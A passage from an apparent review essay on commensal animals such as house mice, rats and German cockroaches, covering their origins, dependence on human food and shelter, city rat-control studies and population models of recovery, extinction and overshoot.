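Brain size no longer had a clear effect when González-Suárez and colleagues added it to their model (coefficient 0.2, standard error 0.19). They suggest that variation in adult size and a large native range capture flexibility better than brain size does, at least for the 55 species with the necessary data. Both mammal studies draw on the same database, so their disagreement comes mainly from which traits they included.

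The measure of variation has a serious weakness. González-Suárez and colleagues had no data on variation within single populations, so they compared figures that different studies reported for each species. Ten sika deer from one park may vary far less than sika deer as a whole. However, they cite an experiment that tested founders directly and found that groups of dissimilar pygmy grasshoppers were more likely to establish than groups of the same size whose members were more alike.

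Traits like these can help predict which introductions succeed. The models in *Global risk assessment for the success of bird introductions* used habitat breadth, brain size and the number of founders, and correctly classified over 80 percent of introductions in Europe and Australia. That figure would be less impressive if most introductions there had the same outcome. For the mammals in the 2015 study, for example, always guessing "success" would have been right 76 percent of the time.

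All of these studies measure establishment rather than survival over centuries. Sol and colleagues excluded introductions less than 20 years old, and González-Suárez and colleagues excluded those after 1985, so most of the populations they counted as successes had already had at least a couple of decades to fail. Two decades is a sensible test of whether a population has taken hold, but it is a tiny fraction of the time that house mice have lived with people.

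The effects may also fade as a population grows. In the 2015 model, variation within a species mattered a lot when people released fewer than 100 animals and very little when they released 1,000. A town's rat population, if it numbers many thousands, is well past that point. Breadth might matter again if poison or famine reduced the rats to a few dozen, but these studies did not test that. Over longer periods, Sol and colleagues expect persistence to depend on how well the population adapts to its new surroundings.

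### The German cockroach

The German cockroach eats almost anything but lives almost only in buildings. This makes it a good test of which kind of generalism an animal needs to live among people for a long time.

The German cockroach's origin was unclear because it was first recorded in central Europe, about 250 years ago, but its close relatives live in Africa and Asia. Tang, Vargo and colleagues (2024), in *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread*, analysed DNA from 281 German cockroaches from 17 countries. In one gene of 1,536 DNA letters, the German cockroaches differed from the Asian cockroach, *Blattella asahinai*, at only about nine letters, and from two other related species at more than 80.

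Tang and colleagues estimate from the wider genome that the German cockroach evolved from the Asian cockroach about 2,100 years ago, probably by adapting to settlements in India or Myanmar. It spread west to the Middle East about 1,200 years ago, when the Islamic caliphates were expanding their trade and armies, and east about 390 years ago, probably on European trading ships. It entered Europe about 270 years ago and reached most of the rest of the world in the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

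These dates depend on models of population history, but the date for Europe fits well with the earliest written records, from the 1760s. Cockroaches from 44 of the 53 sites with data also shared the same version of the gene, as expected after a recent spread.

The German cockroach tolerates cold poorly. Tang and colleagues think that faster transport helped it survive long journeys, and that plumbing and indoor heating let it settle in places that had been too cold, such as Russia, without becoming any hardier.

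The Asian cockroach lives around the Bay of Bengal and has invaded farmland in the southern United States, so it can survive outdoors. Its descendant, the German cockroach, apparently cannot, but has spread much further. In Scientific American's *How Did Cockroaches Reach Global Domination?*, Tang compared the Asian cockroach to a wolf and the German cockroach to a dog. The analogy fits their ancestry and the German cockroach's life with people, but people wanted dogs and have tried hard to get rid of cockroaches.

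A species can last about two thousand years among people and spread around the world without using many habitats or tolerating much cold, as the German cockroach has. Its broad diet presumably helped, because the food in kitchens varies so much from place to place. But diet is unlikely to explain why the German cockroach in particular did so well. About 40 other cockroach species are known pests, and Tang and colleagues attribute the German cockroach's dominance in buildings to its resistance to insecticides.

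### Generalists, or specialists in a widespread habitat?

The best case for calling long-lasting commensals generalists comes from large comparisons of city animals. Ducatez, Sayol and colleagues, in *Are Urban Vertebrates City Specialists, Artificial Habitat Exploiters, or Environmental Generalists?*, used habitat records for 25,985 species of land vertebrates. Only 9 percent of the birds, 7 percent of the mammals, 5 percent of the reptiles and 4 percent of the amphibians live in cities. Most of these city species also live in other habitats that people have made or altered, such as farmland and rural gardens. The share ranges from 73 percent for mammals to 94 percent for amphibians.

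City species also used a wider range of natural habitats. Ducatez and colleagues left artificial habitats out of their measure of breadth, so living in a city could not inflate a species' score. The result held even when they compared city species only with species that live in some kind of artificial habitat. *Avian trait specialization is negatively associated with urban tolerance* similarly reports that more specialized bird species tolerate cities less well.

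The black rat fits this description, since it lives in New Zealand's forests as well as in houses. Black rats would survive in the forests even if people made every building rat-proof.

However, the habitat records are for whole species, so they can miss populations that depend entirely on buildings. Well-studied species may also appear more generalist than they are because people have looked for them in more places. The data describe animals that live in cities now, including many that may have arrived recently, so they are only indirect evidence about animals that have stayed for millennia.

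These animals could be called specialists, because how well they do depends closely on the places people build. At Ain Mallaha, house mice declined relative to wild mice when people moved more often. House sparrows may have evolved to digest starch better as they began eating grain. The German cockroach is the clearest example, because it has no known outdoor populations.

Specializing in buildings is less risky than specializing in a small or rare habitat, because buildings provide warmth, shelter and food across most of the world. Cities also tend to even out the seasonal changes that animals face outdoors. An animal that does well in one heated kitchen will probably do well in another a thousand miles away. Its population in one building may die out, but there will be other populations nearby.

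The human habitat has been less uniform than this view may suggest. House mice have lived in Natufian huts, Bronze Age ports and blocks of flats, and the food available to them has changed just as much. An animal that could eat only one kind of grain, or nest in only one kind of wall, would probably not have lasted. The ancestors of today's commensals also had to be flexible enough to move in with people.

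"Broad diet, variable habitat breadth" therefore describes the long-lasting commensals more accurately than either label. They can all eat much of what people grow, store or throw away, but they differ widely in how well they can live away from people. This affects how people could get rid of them. Cleaner, better-sealed buildings could in principle eliminate German cockroaches from a whole country, because the cockroaches have nowhere else to live. The same measures would clear black rats from New Zealand's houses, but rats from the forests could recolonize them.

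## Dependence on people for food, shelter and transport

People provide house mice, rats and house sparrows with a steady supply of food, shelter from the weather, places with few natural enemies, and transport, mostly without wanting to. Not every population needs all four. The black rats in New Zealand's forests needed people only to reach the country, while the German cockroach needs heated buildings all its life.

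### What people provide

Richardson, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming*, report that commensal rats live mainly on food that people throw away. House mice evolved to eat grass and seeds, but they can eat almost anything, according to Witmer and Jojola (2006) in *What's Up with House Mice?*. A mouse eats 10 to 20 percent of its own weight each day, or two to four grams for a 20-gram mouse, so a kilogram of spilled grain is enough to feed at least 250 mice for a day. Mice can get enough water from solid food that they don't need to drink.

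Some of the worst infestations are in dairies, cattle feedlots, poultry houses and zoos. Food, water and shelter stay much the same there all year, and staff cannot use traps and poison freely without endangering the animals in their care.

Shelter matters because small mammals lose heat quickly. In cold weather a rat must stay under cover longer or eat more to keep warm. Rat numbers in New York peak in late summer and are lowest in midwinter, whereas rat numbers in the tropics change little with the seasons. House mice that live with people can often breed all year, while those that live away from people tend to breed seasonally and their numbers swing widely. Plenty of food can partly make up for a lack of warmth, since mice have survived and even bred in cold stores for meat.

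Cities also have fewer natural predators. Coyotes and birds of prey eat rats, but predators tend to avoid the most densely built areas. One urban study cited by Richardson and colleagues found that feral cats preyed on rats at a rate of under 1 percent. Witmer and Jojola think that cats mostly take "surplus" mice and do not eliminate a population. People also try to control rats, at a worldwide cost of about $500 million a year by one estimate.

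Ships evidently carried house mice to the South Atlantic islands from several places. *House Mice in the Atlantic Region*, a study of DNA from 2,765 mice in 47 countries and oceanic archipelagos, traces the islands' mice mainly to northern Europe, with contributions from southern Europe and from Atlantic archipelagos such as Madeira.

New mice arriving on an island may have little lasting effect if mice already live there. *Colonization, mouse-style* (Gabriel, Jóhannesdóttir and colleagues, 2010) discusses a study of 437 mice from Kerguelen, a remote archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean that Europeans first saw in 1772. Many ships from many ports must have brought mice there. Yet the mice on the main island and most of the smaller islands had remarkably similar mitochondrial DNA, which suggests that they descend from a single colonization. Females that arrived later presumably failed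 to survive or find mates. Later males could have left descendants undetected, because mitochondrial DNA is inherited from the mother.

Transport therefore probably matters most when a place has no mice, because none have arrived yet or the earlier ones died out. It cannot keep animals alive where they have nothing to eat. Of the things people provide to commensals, food is the one they could most easily change for most species.

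### A model of food that keeps arriving

Kitchen waste is a donor-controlled resource, meaning its rate of supply does not depend on how much the consumer takes. If rats empty a restaurant's bin tonight, the restaurant will throw away just as much tomorrow. Living food, by contrast, has to grow back from whatever the animals leave.

A simple model of rats living on waste needs two equations:

dR/dt = S − mR − aRN

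dN/dt = eaRN − dN

The first gives the change in the amount of food lying around, and the second gives the change in the number of rats. The symbols mean the following:

- R is the amount of food available at a given moment, in kilograms.
- N is the number of rats.
- S is the supply, or how many kilograms of edible waste people put out each day.
- m is the share of the available food that disappears each day without a rat eating it, because it rots or somebody clears it away.
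- a is the share of the available food that one rat finds and eats each day.
- e is the number of new rats that each kilogram of eaten food produces.
- d is the share of the rats that die each day. The last term of the second equation is d multiplied by N.

At equilibrium, neither the food nor the number of rats is changing. Setting the second equation to zero and dividing by N gives eaR = d, so the amount of food at equilibrium is

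R* = d/(ea).

Setting the first equation to zero gives S = R*(m + aN*), which rearranges to N* = S/(aR*) − m/a. Substituting for R* then gives the number of rats:

N* = eS/d − m/a.

The ratio d/e is the amount a rat has to eat each day for births to balance deaths. If it is 25 grams and no food goes to waste (m is zero), a kilogram of edible waste a day feeds 40 rats, and half a kilogram feeds 20.

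In practice, some of the food will rot or be taken away as rubbish. Suppose half of the available food is lost this way each day (m = 0.5) and each rat finds 5 percent of it (a = 0.05). Then m/a is 10, and a kilogram a day supports 30 rats, which eat 750 grams while 250 grams is lost. Halving the supply to 500 grams cuts the population by two thirds, to 10 rats, because 250 grams is still lost and only 250 grams is left for them to eat. At a supply of 250 grams a day or less, the population dies out.

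Clearing the waste twice as fast would also help. With m at 1, the original kilogram would support 20 rats instead of 30. Bins that make food twice as hard to find would halve a and have the same effect.

The equilibrium is stable, so the population returns to it after a disturbance. If there are too many rats, they eat the food down below R*, and deaths outnumber births until the population shrinks back to equilibrium. If poison kills half the rats, uneaten food builds up above R*, and births outnumber deaths until the population recovers.

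To check this formally, one writes down how small departures from equilibrium change over time. The result is the matrix

| | Effect of extra food | Effect of extra rats |
|---|---|---|
| On the rate of change of food | −(m + aN*) | −aR* |
| On the rate of change of rats | eaN* | 0 |

The sum of the diagonal entries is −(m + aN*), which is always negative. The determinant, which is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, is ea²R*N*, which is positive as long as there are rats. In a system of two equations, these signs guarantee that small disturbances die away. If 0.5 percent of the 30 rats in the example die each day, a small gap between the actual population and N* closes by half in about six months. With other values, the population may swing above and below N* for a while before it settles.

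The outcome is different when nobody renews the food. If rats live in an abandoned granary with 100 kilograms of grain that never rots, S and m are both zero. The first equation becomes dR/dt = −aRN, and the grain shrinks for as long as there are rats to eat it, so no rat population can last. Ten rats that each eat 25 grams a day, and that double in number every two months, would finish the grain in about five months, by which time there would be about 56 rats.

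The rats depend on the supply S that supports them. A population can last indefinitely if S is steady, but its equilibrium size N* falls whenever S does. A fall in S is one possible explanation for the early medieval gap in the black rat's presence in northern Europe, and for the house sparrow's recent decline as farmers spilled less grain.

The model leaves out several things that matter, including winters and the number of places to nest. It also doesn't account for people usually caring whether there are rats. A restaurant that sees rats may buy better bins, in which case the food supply depends on the rats.

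### Do animals that live with people invade more successfully?

Animals associated with people often succeed as invaders, but this could be because people move so many of them. Pets and livestock travel in large numbers, and commensals stow away. Their success might be due entirely to this propagule pressure rather than to their ability to live on farms and in towns.

In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) tried to separate the two explanations. They compiled data on all 2,362 species of freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent, including species never introduced elsewhere. For each species they considered 20 factors: propagule pressure, human affiliation, whether people hunt it, and 17 traits covering population, range, diet, body size and life history. They counted domesticated animals, pets and commensals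 as human affiliates.

Propagule pressure and human affiliation were the two strongest predictors across the three groups of animals and the three steps of introduction, establishment and spread. Both remained strong in analyses that allowed for correlations among the factors. Because affiliation still had a strong effect after the analysis accounted for the number of animals released, Jeschke and Strayer conclude that it probably has an influence of its own, beyond any effect on that number.

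They also found that people were much more likely to take game animals to the other continent than animals they didn't hunt, but the game animals tended to be less likely to establish and spread there. Being useful to people helps an animal get transported but does not necessarily help it afterwards, whereas being able to live in a barn or a town might.

This is decent evidence that a close association with people helps invaders, but it has two weaknesses when used to explain persistence. The category of human affiliates mixes animals that people feed on purpose with animals that people try to kill, so the success of goats is weak evidence about rats. Propagule pressure is also harder to measure for some species than others. Acclimatization societies often recorded the birds they released, but nobody counted the mice in a cargo of grain. If the records understate how many commensals arrived,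 the analysis may have attributed to affiliation some of the effect of larger numbers.

### Rats in sixteen cities

If people supply what rats live on, rat numbers should rise where the numbers of people and buildings rise. Richardson and colleagues tested this in 16 cities, 13 of them in the United States, using 7 to 17 years of residents' complaints and inspection reports from each. Reports of rats rose in 11 cities, with the strongest trends in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in New Orleans, Louisville and Tokyo, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St Louis.

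The team then compared each city's trend with five other facts about the city. Together these explained 66 percent of the differences in trend between cities. The table shows how much each fact contributed to that 66 percent.

| Factor | Share of the explained differences | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in temperature above the long-term average | 40.7 percent | More warming, stronger increase in rats |
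| Share of land with vegetation | 34.3 percent | Less vegetation, stronger increase |
| Human population density | 19.4 percent | Denser population, stronger increase |
| Economic output | 3.4 percent | No clear link |
| Average minimum temperature | 2.3 percent | No clear link |

The results for vegetation and population density are consistent with rats depending on people for food and shelter, since denser, more built-up cities produce more waste and offer more places to nest. But nobody measured the waste itself, so the results test the donor-controlled model only indirectly. Denser cities have also warmed more, which makes the effects of density and warming hard to separate, and a model with five factors can fit 16 cities fairly well by chance.

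The link between warming and rat reports may be real, but how it works is unclear. Warming could help rats by giving them more weeks to forage and breed. If milder winters were the main reason for the link, reports should have risen faster in winter than in summer, and faster in cold cities than in warm ones, but Richardson and colleagues found neither pattern.

Complaints are also an imperfect way to count rats. Studies in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities found that complaints correspond closely to the numbers researchers trap, but residents may have become readier to complain over the years, perhaps because their city made it easier. The trend statistic reflects how consistently reports rose as well as how far, and a longer record tends to make it larger, so Washington's score being three times Boston's does not mean that its rats increased three times as much.

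Cities' efforts to control rats are in some ways more informative. New York greatly increased its use of rat poison between 2014 and 2019, but sightings kept rising. An intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, barely reduced rat numbers. In the model, a burst of poisoning lowers N for a while but doesn't change S, and therefore doesn't change N*. If continuous poisoning doubled the death rate in the earlier example, 10 rats would remain instead of 30, but only while the city kept killing at that rate.

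In late 2023 and early 2024, New York began requiring buildings in certain neighbourhoods to put rubbish in containers instead of leaving bags on the pavement. It also made people wait four hours longer before putting rubbish out. Early figures from 2024 suggested that rat complaints in those areas might be lower than in recent years. The trial was short and had no firm result, but unlike poison, it targeted the rats' food supply.

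Tokyo and New Orleans both had declining trends. Richardson and colleagues point to Tokyo's high standards of hygiene and to residents who quickly publicize rats and dirty conditions on social media. New Orleans looks for rats before anyone complains and works with residents and other city departments. These explanations came after the fact and cover only two of the 16 cities, but they fit the idea that rats do worse where people respond to them by cleaning up.

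### Where people left

The most direct way to test whether a commensal depends on people is to remove them. People have unintentionally run this test a few times.

Norse settlers took house mice to Iceland and then to Greenland. Jones, Skirnisson and colleagues (2012), in *Fellow travellers*, compared mitochondrial DNA from modern mice with DNA from old bones in both countries. In Iceland, five ancient mice, three of them from around the 10th century, had the DNA type that is most common there today. People have lived in Iceland continuously since the Norse arrived, and the same lineage of mice seems to have lasted with them for a thousand years.

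The Norse colonies in Greenland disappeared around 1450. Five ancient mice from the two main settlements had DNA that differed by one letter from the common Icelandic version, so their ancestors probably came from Iceland. The modern mice that Jones and colleagues tested, from the town of Narsaq, belong to a different subspecies and have a DNA type that is widespread in Denmark and Sweden. Most likely, the Norse mice died out and ships from Denmark brought new ones, perhaps after contact increased in the 1700s.

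Greenland is a good example of transport restocking a place that had lost its mice, but the evidence is thin. The ancient mice lived between about 1015 and 1165, some three centuries before the Norse disappeared, so nobody knows whether the mice outlasted the Norse or died out first. Only two modern mice represent all of Greenland. Some Norse mice may have survived until Danish mice replaced them, though the Kerguelen evidence suggests that established mice are hard to displace.

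The evidence from St Kilda, a group of small islands 41 miles west of North Uist in the Outer Hebrides, is closer to an experiment because we know exactly when people left. The last 36 residents were evacuated in 1930 at their own request. A house mouse and a field mouse lived on the islands at the time. The house mouse became extinct, while the field mouse, according to the National Trust for Scotland's *unique species and wildlife*, is still common on Hirta, the main island.

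A University of St Andrews museum record dates the extinction to eight years after the evacuation, and other accounts give a shorter time. Either is fast enough to count as a collapse.

The St Andrews record attributes the extinction to the mice's reliance on human habitation for food. The Fair Isle Bird Observatory's *Mice* says the reasons are not precisely known, but suggests that field mice may have moved into the house mice's habitat and somehow prevented them from breeding. No one seems to have watched the mice closely enough at the time to establish the cause.

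St Kilda probably still had enough food for house mice after 1930, which is a problem for the simpler explanation, loss of food. The island's field mice live mainly on snails, insects, moss and seeds, and also eat dead sheep and birds. House mice can live on similar food, although on St Kilda the field mice were already eating it. On Kerguelen, where the average summer temperature can be as low as 8°C, house mice live outdoors and feed mostly on invertebrates.

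Fair Isle, between Orkney and Shetland, supports this view. It has the same two kinds of mice, but people still live there and the house mice have survived. The presence of field mice alone is evidently not enough to eliminate house mice.

Competition is a much less likely explanation for the loss of Greenland's Norse mice, because south-west Greenland has no native mice or lemmings. Winters there are much colder than on St Kilda or Kerguelen, and the mice may have frozen or starved without heated houses and stored hay and grain. *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* reports that house sparrows north of the Arctic Circle also live almost exclusively close to human habitation. A commensal may need people to survive in a harsh climate even if it has no competitors.

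### Weeds that people stopped sowing

A commensal can lose its support even if people stay. The best examples are plants, though they are not commensals in the sense used for animals. Many archaeophytes, which are plants that people brought to a region of Europe before about 1500, came as weeds among early crops. Cornflowers and corncockle grew in European grain fields for many centuries, but both declined steeply as farming modernized, even though Europe kept growing enormous amounts of grain.

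Corncockle depended on farmers to sow its seeds, which do not survive for long in the soil. The seeds are hard to separate from wheat by simple sieving, so farmers who harvested them with the crop sowed them again the following year. When farmers began to use properly cleaned seed, they stopped replanting the weed, and it all but vanished from fields in countries such as Britain. Herbicides, heavy use of fertilizer and denser crops reduced many other old weeds.

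Corncockle lost its transport, even though wheat fields still offered plenty of light, soil and open ground. Common poppies, also ancient weeds in much of Europe, have declined less severely, partly because their seeds can lie in the soil for decades until someone disturbs it. A species that has lasted for centuries by relying on one human habit may be easy to remove once that habit changes, and people may remove it without trying to.

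### Islands where nobody feeds them

House mice and rats don't always die out without people, which weakens the case for dependence. House mice live on Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where the only residents are the staff of a weather station. According to National Geographic's *Attack of the killer mice*, researchers found in 2005 that the mice were eating seabird chicks alive. On uninhabited Antipodes Island, south-east of New Zealand, mice reached 104 per hectare in dense coastal grass before conservationists eradicated them. Brown rats came ashore from a shipwreck on an uninhabited island in the Aleutians in about 1780 and lived there without human food until conservationists poisoned them in 2008.

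Competition from other rodents may explain why house mice died out on St Kilda but thrived on Gough. Gough has no other introduced mammals, and Antipodes had no other rodents. Witmer and Jojola report that house mice compete poorly with rats and established native rodents. They conclude that this is why house mice usually live off the land only where such rivals are missing, as on remote islands and Australian farmland.

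The donor-controlled model suggests how this could work. R* is the amount of uneaten food at which a population holds its numbers. If two species eat the same food, the one with the lower R* will displace the other. For example, field mice on a patch of grassland might need 300 grams of uneaten food to hold their numbers, while house mice need 500. Either species could live there alone. If they live there together, the field mice eat the food down to 300 grams, and the house mice dwindle because they can't find enough to replace their dead.

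The advantage may be reversed indoors. House mice have lived in buildings for thousands of years and can get through a hole 6 millimetres wide. If their R* is lower than the field mouse's in a house or barn, they can persist there even if field mice outcompete them in the grassland outside. When people leave, the indoor food goes too, and the house mice have to compete where they are weaker. On an island without rivals, they can survive with a high R* as long as enough food keeps arriving.

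| Place | People | Other rodents | House mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Isle | Resident | Field mice | Present |
| St Kilda after 1930 | Left | Field mice | Died out |
| Gough Island | Weather station only | None | Abundant |
| Antipodes Island | None | None | Abundant until people eradicated them |
| New Zealand forests | Few | Black rats and others | Present but patchy where rats are common |

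The comparison is suggestive, but islands differ in other ways too. Gough and Antipodes also lack cats and stoats, so their mice might be abundant because nothing hunts them, though evidence from New Zealand makes that less likely to be the main reason. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* reports that stoats kill many mice there but normally don't affect how abundant mice are. Rats have a clear effect. In forests with little ground cover, mice are scarcer where there are rats than in nearby places without them, even where the mice breed equally well.

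Food is only part of the reason, because black rats also kill mice and frighten them away from open ground. Mice survive best under thick cover, where rats are scarcest. In one fenced sanctuary with no rats, mice reached 157 per hectare in autumn, though they fell to 15 by midwinter. *Population dynamics and resource availability drive seasonal shifts*, a study of house mice on the Farallon Islands off California, notes that mice can be especially damaging on islands where rats have been eradicated.

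A house mouse may therefore depend on people in one place but not in another, even if its diet and breeding rate are the same in both. To predict whether the mice would die out if people left, one would have to know which other species live there and how cold the winters are.

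## Rapid reproduction, recovery and overshoot

Rapid reproduction, the last of the three candidate traits, is easy to overrate because most animals die young. For *A Two-Year Ecological Study of Norway Rats*, researchers trapped 802 brown rats in Salvador, Brazil, and estimated a birth rate of 79 young a year. Yet they found no significant difference in the number of rats between seasons. If the rate is per female, numbers were steady and a typical female bred for about a year, then only about two of her 79 young lived to replace her and a mate, and the other 97 percent died first.

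The growth rate r already accounts for these deaths, but a city full of rats has little room for more, so r matters mostly after something has reduced their numbers, when a high r speeds recovery. But if crowding slows growth only after a delay, a high r can also make a population overshoot what its surroundings can support, and crash.

### Recovery after a loss

In the logistic model, the time a population takes to grow from a fraction p of its carrying capacity to a larger fraction q is

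t = (1/r) × ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))].

For growth from 10 to 90 percent of K, the expression in square brackets equals 81, and its natural logarithm is about 4.39. Recovery therefore takes 4.39/r. A rat population that grows at 0.2 a month needs about 22 months, and one that grows at 0.4 a month needs about 11. The table shows how long recovery would take at 0.2 a month after kills of different sizes in a full population.

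| Share killed | Months to return to 90 percent of K |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 11 |
| 90 percent | 22 |
| 99 percent | 34 |
| 99.9 percent | 46 |
| 100 percent | Never, unless rats arrive from elsewhere |

Cutting the number of survivors to a tenth delays recovery by only about a year. If a city had 10,000 rats and killed all but ten, it would have nearly as many as before within four years.

Rats may breed faster when there are fewer of them. In Baltimore in the 1940s, the ecologist David Davis found that the pregnancy rate doubled in the months after each reduction in rat numbers, according to the history website Environment and Society. Rats also move in from neighbouring areas.

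Hein and Jacob (2015), in *Recovery of small rodent populations after population collapse*, report that populations take from a couple of days to several years to recover, depending on the species and the disturbance, and conclude that most eventually return to their earlier numbers. A recovery within days must be due to immigration, since no rodent breeds that fast.

*Evaluation of the impact of chemical control on the ecology of Rattus* (Pertile, Lustosa and colleagues, 2022) cites two examples of rats rebounding in large cities. Poisoning in London reduced rat numbers by only 10 percent, and they recovered within six months. In São Paulo, a campaign reduced infestation by 64 percent, but six months later the reinfestation rate was 80 percent. Infestation can rebound faster than the number of rats, because a few rats are enough to reinfest a building.

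Pertile and colleagues also examined a 2015 poisoning campaign in Pau da Lima, a poor neighbourhood of Salvador. In the two valleys where the city's pest-control staff poisoned rats, researchers caught 31 brown rats before the campaign, 32 about three months after it and 25 about six months after it, with similar trapping effort each time. They had chosen trapping sites where they had caught rats before, which would tend to produce an apparent decline even if the poison did nothing. The lack of a clear decline is therefore fairly strong evidence that the campaign had little lasting effect.

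The campaign missed many rats. Staff inspected only 634 of the 939 houses, mostly because nobody was home at the others. They put no poison in 22 percent of the infested houses, because children or animals could have eaten it. Only 43 houses received all three recommended rounds.

*Population dynamics of synanthropic rodents after a chemical and infrastructural intervention* (Awoniyi, Venegas-Vargas and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result from the same valleys. Between 2014 and 2017, the researchers set out soot-coated plates at 117 points and checked them for paw prints, tail marks and scratches. Signs of rodents fell from 70 percent before the interventions to 28 percent afterwards. They began to rise again after almost a year, but were still below the original level when the study ended.

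However, the city had also been altering open sewers and paving roads and squares in all three valleys. Signs of rodents also fell in the valley without poison, with a sharp drop before the poisoning began. Awoniyi and colleagues found a smaller overall decline in the poisoned valleys than in the unpoisoned one. The building work may well have caused much of the lasting improvement by reducing the number of rats the neighbourhood could support. Before the interventions, infestation was more closely linked to access to sewers than to access to food.

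These studies counted different things, and neither followed individual rats. They don't show how much of any recovery came from breeding and how much from immigration. This matters for control because clearing a larger area reduces immigration but doesn't slow breeding. *Population recovery of alien black rats Rattus rattus* (Hansen, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes reinvasion after incomplete control as a major challenge that is still poorly understood.

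### Growth rate and time to extinction

Fast recovery should also help a population survive natural setbacks. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, used a simple model to work out how much. In the model, the population grows at a constant average rate until it reaches the carrying capacity, K, and then stops growing. It counts as extinct when only one individual is left.

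Suppose that good and bad years raise and lower the growth rate of the whole population. If r is the average growth rate and V is its variance from year to year, a population that starts at K lasts on average

T = (2 / (Vc)) × [(K^c − 1)/c − ln K], where c = 2r/V − 1.

When c is zero, this becomes T = (ln K)²/V. The table gives some results, with r and V measured per year.

| Average growth rate, r | Variance, V | c | Expected years to extinction, K = 100 | Expected years to extinction, K = 1,000 |
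|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 56 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 106 | 239 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 944 | 9,921 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,888 | 19,842 |

With a variance (V) of 0.2 and a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000, raising the growth rate from 0.05 to 0.2 multiplies the expected time to extinction by about 100. Halving the variance can have a similar effect, extending the expected time from 239 years to nearly 20,000 at a growth rate of 0.1.

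Bad years can do more harm than equally common good years repair, as with the island mice in the first section. In Lande's model, the long-run growth rate is r − V/2, so a population can shrink even when r is positive if its environment varies enough.

The long-run rate also determines how much a large carrying capacity helps. When c is 1, a tenfold increase in K makes the expected time to extinction about ten times longer. When the long-run rate is negative, the expected time grows with the logarithm of K, so for large populations, raising K from a thousand animals to a million only doubles it.

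Even a modest population can last a very long time in a variable environment if its long-run growth rate is well above zero. Some earlier work had suggested that only enormous populations could last long, but Lande traced this conclusion to an assumption that made the long-run growth rate negative.

Chance also affects individual animals, for example when most of a small group's young happen to be male. But such accidents average out in large populations. If they are the only risk, the expected time to extinction rises almost exponentially with the carrying capacity, K, so they are a minor threat to a city's rats.

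Lande treated catastrophes separately. If catastrophes each kill a share δ of the population and happen λ times a year on average, they lower the long-run growth rate by −λ ln(1 − δ). The same formula gives a rough idea of how repeated poisoning would affect rats.

A rat population that grows at a rate of 0.2 a month grows at 2.4 a year. A yearly campaign that killed 90 percent of the rats would lower this rate by about 2.3, leaving a long-run rate of 0.1, so the population would probably persist for a long time. A campaign that killed 95 percent would lower the rate by 3, and the population would eventually die out. For a species whose population grows at only 0.5 a year, killing 40 percent a year would be enough to eliminate it. This calculation assumes that each campaign kills the same share even when few animals are left, and that the animals don't evolve resistance to the poison.

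A high growth rate therefore helps a population survive repeated but incomplete losses. But Lande's model holds carrying capacity constant, and the fate of northern Europe's Roman-era black rats suggests that this assumption may be wrong over centuries.

### When fast growth causes a crash

In Lande's model, growth stops exactly at K, so a population can never overshoot. In the Ricker model, which the fisheries biologist William Ricker devised in the 1950s, it can:

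N(t+1) = N(t) × exp[r(1 − N(t)/K)].

N(t) is the number of animals in one generation and N(t+1) is the number in the next. Crowding affects growth only once per generation, based on the number of animals at the start of that generation. The table shows what happens when K is 1,000 and the population starts small.

| r per generation | Maximum growth per generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | Rises smoothly to 1,000 |
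| 1.5 | 4.5 times | Overshoots slightly, then settles at 1,000 |
| 2.8 | 16 times | Keeps swinging irregularly; the highest possible peak is about 2,160, and the next value is about 84 |
| 3.5 | 33 times | Can peak near 3,480, and the next value is below one |

At r = 2.8, the largest generation comes after one of about 357 animals. Those animals have plenty of room, so they leave about 2,160 descendants, more than twice what the habitat can support. The descendants breed so poorly, or die in such numbers, that the next generation has only 84 animals. Those 84 have room again and leave about 1,090 descendants.

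At r = 3.5, the population falls to about 0.6 of an animal after its highest peak. If 0.6 is the average number of survivors, and each animal survives or dies independently, the chance that none survive is about 55 percent. A single survivor could restart the population only if it were already pregnant or could breed alone.

Fast breeding thus deepens a crash as well as speeding recovery from it. The depth of the crash depends on how much a population can grow before crowding takes effect. A rat population growing at 0.2 a month would need to grow for 14 months without any effect of crowding to match the example with r = 2.8. That seems unlikely in a city, because rats there can breed all year and young rats soon compete with adults for food.

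Some other animals do respond late. In the 1950s, the Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept caged sheep blowflies and gave the adults a fixed ration of food. Well-fed flies laid many eggs, but the eggs took about two weeks to become adults, and by then there were far too many flies for the ration. The number of flies swung between almost none and several thousand roughly every 40 days. Numbers can therefore swing even when the food supply is steady. The previous section's model might suggest otherwise because it had no delay.

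Vole and lemming populations in many northern regions rise and crash every three to five years. One likely cause is that weasels and other predators breed more slowly than their prey, so they are still numerous after the prey have begun to decline. House mice in Australia's grain belt sometimes reach many hundreds per hectare, then crash within weeks as food runs out and disease spreads. The mice have remained in the region because some survive the crashes and quickly rebuild the population.

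It is much less clear how often overshoot alone causes extinction. *The route to extinction in variable environments* describes models in which populations go extinct directly from high numbers, without first spending a long time at low numbers. It acknowledges that this seems unnatural and that suitable data are scarce. In the wild, a few animals often find enough food or shelter to survive, or others arrive from populations that did not crash.

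### Fast breeders among mammals and birds

If fast growth helps small populations escape extinction, fast-breeding species should succeed more often when people introduce them. Studies of mammals mostly support this, but studies of birds do not.

*The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analysed 518 mammal species, including 172 that people had introduced outside their native range. It counted a species as established if at least one introduced population had lasted as long as the species' maximum lifespan. It also allowed for how closely related the species were and how many places people had taken them to.

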